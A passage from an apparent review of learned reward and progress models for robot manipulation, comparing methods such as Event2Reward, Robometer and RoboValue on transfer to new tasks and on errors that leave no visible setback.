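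In *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) suspect that the underlying model is also part of the problem. VLMs learn mostly from still images or widely spaced frames, so the researchers built their scorer on a world model, which learns how scenes change over time. They report the best VOC on standard benchmarks and the best results on their own set of 800 imperfect runs, in which people labeled every frame. According to *Event2Reward*, their training labels that show progress falling come from reversed video. Training a VLM on the same labels would show how much the world model contributes.

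### Whether the gains reach new tasks

Most of these gains come from tasks that the reward model had already trained on. ReTVL and REMORA were tested on new runs of their training tasks. Event2Reward excluded LIBERO from its general training, but then adapted to each group of LIBERO tasks with 200 runs. Policies trained with the adapted model had an average success rate of 63%, compared with 48% for Robometer, which had the same adaptation data, and 44% for the task's own reward alone.

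The general training on marked events contributed little to this. On ten LIBERO tasks, leaving it out lowered the final success rate from 72% to 70%, or from 67% to 64% with only four adaptation runs per task. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated trainings. But adaptation on real robots took only five successful and five flawed runs per task, and about a minute to mark the events. After 30 minutes of training, policies succeeded in 60% of attempts at three insertion tasks, compared with 38% using Robometer.

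RoboValue is a harder test of transfer because its evaluators had at most one demonstration of each task. Robo-Dopamine 2.0, whose training includes failures and recoveries, passed 39% of the recovery runs, while the original version of the same size passed 37%. The two versions differ in other ways, so this is only a rough indication that training on setbacks helps less on unfamiliar tasks.

### Errors without a visible setback

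A label can decrease at an error only if a person or simulator has identified the error. The simulated failures in *DenseReward* are collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects, and ReSTEP's errors include empty grasps and drops. ReTVL needs an operator who notices the mistake and tries again. If a robot gently sets the block down beside the bowl and withdraws, nothing is dropped and nobody retries, so these methods may have no event to learn from.

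*Event2Reward* comes closest to covering this case. Its annotators mark the point after which a failed run makes no further progress, and later frames must not score higher than that point. But to use such a label, the model has to distinguish "beside" from "in", or the right object from a similar one. When RoboValue changed only the object in the instruction, Robometer preferred the true instruction in 54% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 61% and Flora in 81%, where chance is 50%.

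The policy experiments don't test this ability either. Fang and colleagues found that adding their score raised success from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket, with ten trials each. But their robots also received a separate signal when the task was complete, as did those in *Event2Reward*. The learned score guided the robot during the task, but the experiments never relied on it alone to distinguish a ball in the basket from one just beside it.
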